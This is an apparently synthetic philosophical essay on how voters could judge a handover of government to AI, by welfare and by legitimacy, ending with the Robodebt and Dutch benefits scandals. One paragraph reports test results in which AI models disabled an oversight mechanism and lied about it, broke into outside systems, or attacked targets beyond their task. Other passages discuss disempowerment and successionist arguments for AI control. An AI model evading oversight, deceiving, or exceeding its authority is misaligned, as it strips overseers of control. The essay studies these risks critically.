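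Like a prospective parent, she must also decide how to weigh her present preferences against the ones she may acquire. If she aims to be impartial and expects to be just as rational and well informed in ten years, it seems arbitrary to ignore what she will want then. Giving both sets of preferences equal weight avoids this, though she may have to act partly on wishes she now finds repellent. It also matters which future preferences she includes. Sebo and Paul describe a case in which she would prefer law if she became an academic, finance if she became a lawyer and academia if she became a banker. If she judges each career by the preferences it would give her, she will reject all three. She could consider all three sets together, but impartiality would then seem to require her to consider other people's actual and possible preferences too, which would add to the unknown preferences she has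 to consider.

Sebo and Paul concede that some cases are easy because the change is always good or always bad. Much ordinary help is like this. Someone who pays to protect a child from malaria doesn't need to imagine the child's inner life, because a great many people have had the disease and found it bad. Welfare is a fairly secure guide when help prevents a familiar harm or restores a condition that people know, but it is much less secure when the help would give people a life that neither they nor their helpers have known.

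The difficulty also applies to groups. Sebo and Paul allow that a company or a society may not have conscious experiences, but they think it can have beliefs, values and preferences, and that a decision such as opening its borders can change them in ways that are hard to foresee. If a society has no experiences of its own, it has no phenomenal value to estimate, though its members still do. But it may come to approve of open borders because the policy has changed it, so its citizens would have to decide beforehand how much that later approval should count.

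## Judging an AI handover by its effects on welfare

A citizen who cannot imagine life under AI rule might still judge a handover by its results. She can care whether fewer children would die or whether her neighbours could pay their rent, much as Mike May could value independence before he could see. But she lacks a forecast of how much a handover would change these things.

### The case for and against

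Even critics of AI rule expect it to have some benefits. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) allow that a state in which AI systems do much of the administration, policing and judging might have less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and more efficient public services, although its citizens would have little influence over it. The table compares possible gains of this kind with possible losses.

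| | For a handover | Against a handover | What someone would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Better use of medical knowledge and money | Care may decline once nobody needs healthy workers | Years of healthy life gained compared with AI systems under human direction |
| Income | Higher output | People's share of output may shrink | Total output, people's share of it and what would keep that share from falling |
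| Safety from catastrophe | Fewer wars and accidents caused by human misjudgement | AI systems may cause a disaster that nobody can undo | The chance of catastrophe with and without a handover |
| Freedom | Less crime and fewer arbitrary officials | Votes and protests may have no effect | Which choices people would keep, and whether they could win a dispute with the system |
| Relationships | More free time and patient company | People may withdraw from one another | How people would spend their time, and how much a tie to an AI system is worth |

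Almost everything in the last column is a forecast, so a voter who tries to fill it in faces mainly which-ignorance. She also has to compare a handover with using AI while people stay in charge. AI systems might find cures for several diseases, but they could do that while people still decided which research to fund. Suppose that AI research would add six years to average life expectancy if health ministers remained in charge, and seven if AI systems ran the health service. The handover would then add one year, and crediting it with all seven would include six that people could have had without it.

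The safety line can outweigh the others because a catastrophe would be so much larger than an ordinary gain or loss. Suppose that a handover would bring benefits worth 20 on the other four lines together, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is *q* while people govern and *p* after a handover, the expected advantage of the handover is

20 + 1,000 × (*q* − *p*)

If *q* is 1%, the handover has the higher expected value when *p* is below 3%. If *q* is 3%, the threshold rises to 5%. A voter who puts *p* at 4% should therefore oppose the handover in the first case and support it in the second. She needs to know how likely human governments are to blunder into a disaster, as well as how likely AI systems are to cause one.

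### What counts as welfare

How much the voter still needs to know about experience depends on her view of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually group such views into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Health and income matter only because of the experiences they lead to, so every line of the table becomes a prediction about how people will feel, and phenomenal value matters again. A hedonist knows that hunger and most serious illnesses are miserable under any government. She knows much less about how healthy, well-fed people would feel if no human official could help them and nobody needed their work. Kauppinen's evidence of impact bias suggests that they would get used to it, but that evidence comes from people who went on living in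 a society they knew.

Hedonism can also justify handovers that most people would reject. Kulveit and colleagues write that, in the worst economic outcomes, people who had lost all economic influence might still have cheap entertainment in virtual worlds and drugs that made it easy to keep feeling pleasure. If those people really felt good, and continued to, a strict hedonist would have to say that their lives were going well.

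On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Kulveit and colleagues use a similar standard, judging institutions by how well these satisfy what people want and leaving open whether the institutions are also just. A desire theorist needs to know how a life feels only if people want that life for how it feels. But a handover would last for decades, so the theorist also needs to know what people will want later, which depends partly on their culture. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

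AI systems with authority over schools and media could also change what people want. Suppose people have ten wishes and their government fulfils six, or 60%. It could fulfil two more and reach 80%, or it could persuade people to drop three of the unfulfilled wishes and reach about 86%, because it would then be fulfilling six out of seven. A system that maximised the share of fulfilled wishes would choose persuasion.

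A desire theorist can refuse to count desires that come from manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, similarly describes authentic values as a person's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. This distinction is hard to apply to people who grew up under AI rule. Every upbringing shapes what children want, and if AI systems had run the schools for fifty years, nobody could compare those children with a generation raised without AI influence.

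Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Not knowing what a life is like matters least for these theories, because a voter can care about literacy without knowing how it feels to learn from an AI teacher. She still needs forecasts, and she has to decide what belongs on the list. If the list includes freedom in the sense of having a say in public decisions, any handover reduces it, because people give up that say by definition. If the list includes only control over one's private life, a handover might leave freedom intact or increase it.

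The theories lead to different judgments of what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", in which people stay wealthy but lose influence. They compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever, thanks to modern tools and digital media, but are marginal in modern states. A hedonist could accept this future if people enjoyed it. A desire theorist would ask whether they still wanted influence. Someone who counts self-government as an objective good would see a loss, although a large enough gain in health or income might outweigh it.

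### Institutions that need people

People in many countries have become healthier and richer over the last two centuries. A voter filling in the table might expect AI systems to continue this trend by running the same institutions more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues think this inference is unsafe, since institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep economies, states and cultures working roughly in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is unintended. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so an institution that neglects people too badly damages itself. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Kulveit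 and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from people's work. If it lets public health decline until people produce a quarter less, it loses 20 units. If AI systems produce so much that people's work supplies only 5 of every 100 units, the government loses only 1.25 units from the same decline in health. It then has much less to lose by neglecting people, even if its officials are no crueller than before.

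The closest historical example is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from sources such as oil. A government that does not need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. But even a dictator with oil needs people to staff his police, and they may refuse an order or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could remove this last limit by taking over policing and surveillance.

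Oil states also show that people can lose influence without becoming worse off in every respect. Some have provided free health care and high incomes while allowing little political freedom. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though Norwegians still pay high taxes. Pensioners are another partial counterexample, since governments support them without needing their labour. But pensioners vote and have working relatives who vote, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people would fare if nobody's labour were needed.

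Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, people would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues add that the different systems affect one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose their leverage gradually, without planning a handover. People who planned one could at least try to choose the AI systems' aims, and if they made human welfare a lasting aim, the loss of leverage might not matter. However, Kulveit and colleagues think it would not be enough for each AI system to follow its designers' intentions. Companies and states would still compete, and those that kept costly human involvement would tend to lose to those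 that did not.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes a similar argument and concludes that people end up worse off than they were before AI once AI no longer depends on them. The conclusion is milder if human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, since the AI's aims would then not have to match people's interests perfectly, at least in the version the paper uses for its calculations.

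According to the paper, laws and other institutions can protect a weak party by ensuring that a strong one would lose a lot in a conflict, but only while that loss is large compared with what the strong party can produce. A law could also continue to bind AI systems after people had lost all leverage, if something still enforced it, but people's welfare would then depend on the enforcer's aims. Control over computer chips has the same limitation, because it gives leverage to whoever controls the chips, and that might not be the public.

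Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account of people quietly losing their influence includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the resistance that would slow or reverse the process. People act on what they expect, as when bank customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and cause one. Fear of AI could likewise lead to protests, bans or serious conflict long before AI systems could run a country. Jedlička is probably right that people are unlikely to lose influence smoothly. His criticism is less reassuring about a handover, because resistance could prevent one but would be much less effective afterwards.

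According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), individually reasonable decisions to delegate may together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course, but dependence on AI does not have to end in disempowerment. The paper represents people's effective influence by a number from 0 to 1. It acknowledges that any such assessment involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so measurement alone cannot fill in the freedom line of the table.

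### Evidence from partial delegation

People already delegate a good deal of work to AI systems while keeping the power to stop, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The most detailed evidence comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who share code on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

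Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller on measures further removed from writing code. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

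Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks, since people still review code and decide what to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with that elasticity illustrates the effect. If *A* is the amount of AI-written code and *H* is human effort, and the two have equal weight, then

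output = (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to about 1.26. Any further code adds almost nothing.

The researchers also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new applications rose in three of four large marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

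For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly output by only 3.6%. They measured output by counting contributed code, which is weak evidence of whether anybody is better off.

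A government that judged AI officials by the number of permits issued or cases closed would be making the same mistake as a company that counts lines of code. The officials' record might look excellent while housing and justice improved little. The software evidence also comes from settings where people delegated work to AI and checked the results. A handover would remove the human reviewers, which might let the gains reach the public or let through errors the reviewers used to catch.

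The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI support after using it for three months. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Patients may still be better off overall if doctors and AI systems together find more tumours. But if skills fade in this way, people may be unable to take a task back from AI even when they keep the legal right to.

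National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relation between exposure to AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment of younger workers fell in the most exposed American occupations, and that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped while demand for freelance programming of machine-learning systems rose by 24%. These tools still need a good deal of human help, so their effects may be a poor guide to what people's income would be if nobody needed their labour.

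Evidence on relationships is thinner. Some AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be 1.5 million people for every billion users. Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so these figures do not show that chatbots made them lonely.

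*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, warns that people's loss of influence could begin with chatbots. It focuses on "situational disempowerment", which includes cases where a person acts against her own values after relying on an AI system. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the teams' work reflects their human members' values less and less, the economy may drift away from what people care about before any AI system acts independently. The paper distinguishes situational disempowerment from merely deferring to an AI system's advice, which need not leave anyone worse off.

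Delegation also depends on AI systems staying within the authority that people give them. In a laboratory test described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The report's experts judged that systems at the time could not cause a lasting loss of control, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had attacked targets outside its task in simulations. None of this shows how an AI government would behave, but the developers could halt their tests once they discovered the problem, and nobody could count on being able to do that after a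 handover.

### How far expert expectations differ

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI systems "varies greatly". Some experts think human extinction is a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them.

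Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, prepared four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considered all four plausible. In a pilot survey, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave a median of 8%. Some economists expect new jobs to replace those lost, while others expect wages and employment to fall a great deal if AI systems outperform people at nearly every task.

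These experts were not estimating the effects of a deliberate handover, but their disagreement still makes it hard for a voter to choose *p*. Suppose sceptical experts put it at 0.1% and worried experts at 20%. If the chance of catastrophe under human government is 1% and the other benefits are worth 20, as before, she should oppose the handover if she gives the worried experts more than about 15% of the weight. Nobody has a record of past handovers that she could use to decide how much weight they deserve.

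The known reasons therefore do not swamp the unknown ones, because a handover could bring anything from a solid gain to a disaster. A careful voter could still use the table to compare proposals. For example, she could prefer an AI system that runs hospital budgets under a law that parliament can repeal, because it would offer some of the possible health gains, and evidence about the rest, without the same risk.

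### Successors

The discussion so far has considered only human welfare. Successionists think that AI systems could have lives so valuable that people should be willing to let them take over. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella holds a version of this view and organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor". In a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished in part, he says that the aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He told the reporter that the event was not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

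*Should The Future Be Human?* takes a more cautious view and considers what AI systems would need to be acceptable successors to humans. They would need to be conscious, and consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves that AI systems lack. They would also need to be distinct individuals. The essay treats art, philosophy and curiosity as desirable too. Almost any AI system would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal, but it might have no interest in music.

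The demand for consciousness brings back the problem of phenomenal value in its most difficult form, because a voter would have to judge what life is like for beings that may have no experience at all. Dougherty and colleagues' three kinds of evidence give her little help. An AI system's testimony and behaviour are hard to trust because it learned both from human writing. Her own experience of similar things is useful only to the extent that the system's mind resembles hers, which is itself uncertain.

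The difficulty remains even when the numbers are large. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that AI systems will be conscious, and expects a trillion of them. The expected number of conscious AI minds is ten billion, more than the number of people alive today. Their welfare could outweigh everything else in the table if their lives were good, but by the same calculation, creating them would be a catastrophe if their lives were bad. She would be multiplying a small probability by an unknown value, as Mary did when she considered her first date.

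Critics of successionism have objections that don't depend on doubts about AI consciousness. *Why i am not a successionist* favors a future in which human descendants spread more slowly across the planets, even if that future contains less total welfare. *Alignment and succession, the ideology of successionism* uses the analogy of a forest designed with advanced technology. Its trees have handholds and bear peaches or walnuts, it has no ticks or mosquitoes, and its wolves and bears never attack anyone. The writer would love to see such a forest but would not want it to replace all existing forests.

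A successionist can reply that preferring one's own kind is a prejudice, like caring only about one's compatriots. But parents who favour their own children are not usually showing prejudice. She can also argue that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should welcome the next step, but being glad of a past change does not commit a person to giving up her own place for a future one. The preference for human descendants is harder to defend if it would justify any loss of welfare, however large, to beings who really could flourish.

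Successionism also has a gap whether or not partiality is reasonable. If AI systems can flourish, people have a reason to treat them well and perhaps to create more of them, but it doesn't follow that people should give them authority over human affairs. New arrivals can live well in a country without governing it. A successionist would have to show that AI systems could flourish only by ruling, or that they would rule better for everyone, and the second claim depends on the forecasts in the table.

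*Why i am not a successionist* concedes that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor. In the earlier calculation, *q* would then be close to 100%, so a handover could hardly increase the danger to people. The writer thinks the risk of extinction from AI is low, and so sees no such reason to build a successor now.

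## Judging an AI handover by justice and legitimate authority

A voter who cannot predict how AI rule would affect health or income could still read the law that would introduce it and find out who was giving authority to the AI systems, how much, and on what terms. If the terms were unjust, that might be reason enough to oppose the handover, however life under it turned out.

Someone judging an AI handover this way would ask whether the AI systems would have legitimate authority. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, defines legitimacy as the property that coercive public decision-making must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with other things, such as public acceptance. For example, a stranger who marks exam papers more accurately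 than the examiners still has no right to award degrees, even if the students like her.

### What a voter could check in advance

| Question | What she could examine before the vote |
|---|---|
| Who authorised the handover? | Whether the constitution lets a parliament or a referendum give this authority away |
| Did each person have an equal say? | The voting rules, and who could not vote |
| Can people contest decisions? | Rights to reasons, to a hearing and to an independent appeal |
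| Can people remove the authority? | The majority needed for repeal, and who controls the machines |
| Who bears the costs? | Taxes, compensation for lost jobs, and any group that the law exempts or excludes |

A handover to AI is by definition one that people could not readily take back, so there is hardly any need to check whether they could remove the authority. Anyone who thinks that legitimate rulers must be removable can therefore reject every handover now. Giving everyone an equal say is also difficult, because a referendum can give every living adult one vote but none to people born later. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can usually amend them.

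Philosophers disagree about which of these answers matter. Danaher distinguishes pure instrumentalists, who think a procedure is legitimate because of its results, from pure proceduralists, who look only at qualities of the procedure itself. He prefers a mixture. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, and if only procedure mattered, a respectful process could be legitimate however terrible its decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can also think a form of government is justified and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey it.

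### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers with the service conception, which holds that authorities are legitimate when they help people do what they already have reason to do. For example, most people have reason to avoid poisoning themselves but cannot tell which mushrooms are safe, so they do better by obeying a ban on certain species than by judging each mushroom.

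Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. Under the normal justification thesis, people must conform better to the reasons that apply to them by following the authority's directives than by following those reasons directly. Under the independence condition, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for oneself on the matter in question. The authority should also base its directives mainly on reasons its subjects already have, and the directives then replace some of those reasons. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority follows the ban without reconsidering the merits of inflatable toys on each visit.

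Suppose a citizen who judges for herself would save, insure and vaccinate as she has reason to in 70 cases out of 100, but would do so in 90 if she followed an AI system's directives. The system would meet Raz's normal justification thesis for her in those matters. It might still have no authority over whom she marries, even if it chose better than she did. Raz applies this test person by person and matter by matter, so a pharmacist may be less bound by the government's advice on drugs than her customers are. A handover that covered law, taxes and war would have to pass the test for each person and each matter, and continue to pass it over time.

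In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) applies Raz's account to officials' use of AI. Cyr separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An AI system that forecasts floods better than any official has theoretical authority about floods. It would have practical authority to order an evacuation only if residents did better by obeying the order than by considering the forecast themselves.

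The independence condition is the part of Raz's account that a voter could apply without a forecast. She can decide today whether it is more important for a people to make its own decisions about war than to have slightly better ones made for it. But Placani points out that these two values may be incommensurable, in which case the voter could not tell whether the condition was met.

Placani also questions whether people could know that an authority passes the test. Raz requires that they be able to form reliable beliefs about this, although Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to tell whether that is a separate condition of legitimacy. A health ministry could compare an AI system's tumour detection with its doctors' and publish the results. It would be harder to check whether the system had struck the right balance between hospitals and pensions, since people disagree about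 what that balance is.

Raz's critics object, more basically, that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. If Danish ministries would run a neighbouring country better than its own government, the normal justification thesis seems to give Denmark authority over that country. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of outcomes cannot fully explain democratic authority, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the thesis as a test for political authorities. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might supply the missing bond. A defender could also answer the Danish example with the independence condition, claiming that it matters more for a people to govern itself than to be governed well. That seems the better answer, but it would count equally against AI rulers.

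### Power to whoever uses it best

*Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2009) begins with a line from Brecht's *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that "things belong to people who are good for them". In the play, a judge awards a child to the servant who has looked after him instead of the mother who left him behind. Arneson takes a similar view of political power, including the vote, which he sees as a small share of power over other people. He thinks nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to better results. He judges results partly by how well a government protects people's moral rights, so he can reject a tyrant even if the tyrant makes the average citizen richer.

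An AI system would have to show more to Arneson than to Raz. Raz compares obeying an authority with judging for oneself, whereas Arneson compares a form of government with every feasible alternative, including a democracy that takes advice from the same AI system. Suppose that such a democracy would be worth 75 a year, and that AI rule would be worth 80 a year if it went well and −100 if it went badly, with a 10% chance of going badly. Over ten years, the expected value of a handover is

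0.9 × 10 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 × (−100) = 620

compared with 750 for the democracy. If people could end a failed experiment after one year and return to democracy, the expected value of trying AI rule would be

0.9 × 10 × 80 + 0.1 × (−100 + 9 × 75) = 777.5

which is better than either. An instrumentalist therefore has her own reason to care whether people can remove a ruler. But on Arneson's view this is a reason of prudence, which would weaken as the chance of failure fell. With a 1% chance of failure, the handover would be worth 782 and the democracy still 750.

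This reasoning requires someone to choose the scale, which is a problem because a libertarian and a socialist who agreed about every effect of AI rule would still give it different scores. A system that maximised either score would impose one side's idea of a good result on the other. Arneson can reply that majorities also impose their ideas on minorities, but a defeated minority can try to persuade people before the next election.

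### An equal say

Thomas Christiano builds his defence of democracy on this kind of disagreement. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the claim that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and each person tends to understand her own interests and background better than other people's. If a few people decided for everyone, the rest would have good reason to fear that their interests had been misunderstood, and they could see that their judgement counted for less. Christiano concludes that everyone can see they are treated as equals only if each has an equal say. He also argues that a majority loses its authority if it oversteps certain limits, for example by taking the vote away from a minority.

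A critic could say that a handover is perfectly equal because it would take effective votes away from everyone. But Christiano thinks people need a say to correct other people's mistakes about their interests. If an AI system misjudged what deaf people or fishermen needed, they would have no political means of correcting it. This answer is weaker if the system understands everybody's interests better than any parliament would, but its supporters would have to show that it does.

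Democracies are also less equal than the argument suggests. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives good reasons to prefer elections to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy. But it finds representative democracy itself hard to justify by equality, because elected officials have wide discretion between elections. A supporter of AI rule can therefore ask why that inequality is acceptable when inequality under AI rule is not. The best reply is probably that officials' discretion ends at the next election.

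In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) argues that democracy is valuable mainly because it helps to prevent some people from being the social inferiors of others, not because it gives people what they want, makes them autonomous or lets them enjoy civic life. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, nobody who has to obey it is simply under another person's command. On this account, a dictatorship is wrong even if the dictator governs well, because one person stands above the rest.

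But an AI system may not be a person, in which case people under its rule would be nobody's inferiors. Sparks and Jayaram develop this reply in *Rule by Automation* (2022), drawing on Philip Pettit's account of domination, on which a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes with him, because he depends on the master's will. They argue that a citizen whom a police officer may search on "reasonable suspicion" also depends on someone's will, since courts often defer to the officer. An automated system has no will or moods, and nobody has to flatter it.

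Sparks and Jayaram accept that a system can serve its owner, as when a bank encodes its own interests in a loan program. They therefore require that the people's representatives introduce the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept. These conditions are sensible for software that checks tax returns. After a handover, however, the representatives could no longer change the system, so they would have had a say only in introducing it. The argument also concerns systems that apply laws, and a system that wrote the laws and decided on wars would have much more discretion than any police officer.

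The legitimacy of an AI handover depends largely on whether the system would have a will of its own. Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that Kolodny's ideal, like his own, involves avoiding "rule by a will other than one's own". If an advanced AI system pursued aims that nobody had given it, people would be subject to such a will, though not a person's. If it pursued only its designers' aims, the designers would be the superiors. Supporters of the handover would have to show that the system would do neither.

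Some people have other doubts about how much the absence of a will would help. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but only the men could count on the law to punish him, so Gädeke locates the domination in the laws and not in the mugger. An AI system that enforced sexist laws would leave women in the same position even if it had no ill will. Branford, in *Dehumanising Borders*, also objects, on grounds of equality, to using AI in border controls.

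### Rule by experts and rule by algorithm

David Estlund argues that even if some people know best, their expertise does not by itself entitle them to rule. Danaher reconstructs the argument Estlund opposes from three premises. There are right answers by which we should judge public decisions, some people know these answers better than others, and giving those people authority would make good decisions more likely. The argument concludes that they should rule. Estlund rejects this last step because he thinks people can be subject to coercive power only if its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will not agree on who the experts are.

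*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by those most likely to decide correctly, do not apply to rule by AI. The suspicion that experts favour their own class might weigh less against a machine, although the machine may have picked up its makers' prejudices. The paper's own objection is that under any such rule a people would lack adequate opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. For example, a country whose citizens campaigned to abolish slavery achieved something that it would not have achieved if an AI system had abolished slavery for it. A voter could accept this objection before a handover without forecasting the results. But a slave would surely rather be freed by a machine today than by his fellow citizens in thirty years, so the loss of that opportunity could not outweigh grave injustice.

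A more general difficulty for Estlund is that reasonable people object to democracy too. If his requirement excludes rule by experts because some reasonable people would reject it, it should apparently exclude majority rule as well. Estlund answers that giving some people more power than others needs a justification that giving everyone the same power does not. This works against a ruling class, but less clearly against AI rule, which would give no citizen more power than another.

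Danaher models his argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around computer algorithms that shape how people can take part in it, and he sets aside the possibility that machines might seize power for their own ends. He claims that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. He compares algocracy with an Amazon warehouse where a program assigns goods to whatever shelf is free. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement but cannot find anything without the program.

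Danaher thinks that respect for people as equals requires that taxpayers be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to select likely tax evaders, not merely know that it selects them. He sees three obstacles. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, machine-learning programs develop rules that even their programmers may be unable to explain, and programs interact with other programs. Lazar similarly holds that, with rare exceptions, everyone with power must be able to explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf they act. In *Lecture I* (2024), he finds it hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet even basic standards of publicity, and asks on what basis AI companies could consider themselves democratically authorised to build them.

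One reply is that human government is opaque too. Few citizens understand the tax code, and nobody can inspect a judge's thinking to find out whether a defendant's accent affected the sentence. If existing governments meet the standard of comprehension that legitimacy requires, some AI systems may meet it too. If the standard is much higher, no modern state is legitimate. Danaher grants part of this. He reports Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion may protect minorities from unconscious bias, and he accepts that algorithms can bring benefits, such as catching tax evaders. He concludes that people must weigh such gains against the loss of participation and understanding, which requires knowing how large the gains would be.

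*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that democratic legitimacy depends on public discussion between the law and the community, and that AI cannot take part in it. A better explanation of the AI's decisions would not remove this problem. A minister who closes a hospital can be questioned at a public meeting, and she may have relatives who use the hospital. An AI system could answer the same questions, but it would not be a member of the community that has to live with the decision.

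### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two government schemes show how much people can learn from law and procedure before seeing any results. Neither was an AI handover, and one of them, Robodebt, used arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and treated any mismatch with their benefit claims as a debt unless they could disprove it. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims A$500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce her benefit to A$50. The scheme would calculate a debt of 13 ×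 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals reached the same conclusion in individual cases, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In June 2021 the court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government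 pursued them for debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits during the 2010s. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small error, so a parent who could not prove she had paid a €100 contribution might have to repay €10,000. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported, in *Unprecedented Injustice*, that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament for the harshness of the law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned in January 2021. Estimates at the time put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

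Nationality was part of the scandal. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully kept and used data on parents' nationality. For example, a program that picked out risky applications for staff to check used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

| Wrong | Scheme | When someone could have identified it |
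|---|---|---|
| Claiming debts without a legal basis | Robodebt | Before the start, from the legislation |
| Making people disprove a debt | Robodebt | Before the start, from the design |
| Treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk | Dutch | Before use, by anyone who could see the program's indicators |
| Reclaiming a whole benefit for a small error | Dutch | From the rule itself, before officials applied it widely |
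| How many innocent people would have to pay | Both | Only from results |
| How long appeals would fail to stop the scheme | Both | Only from results |

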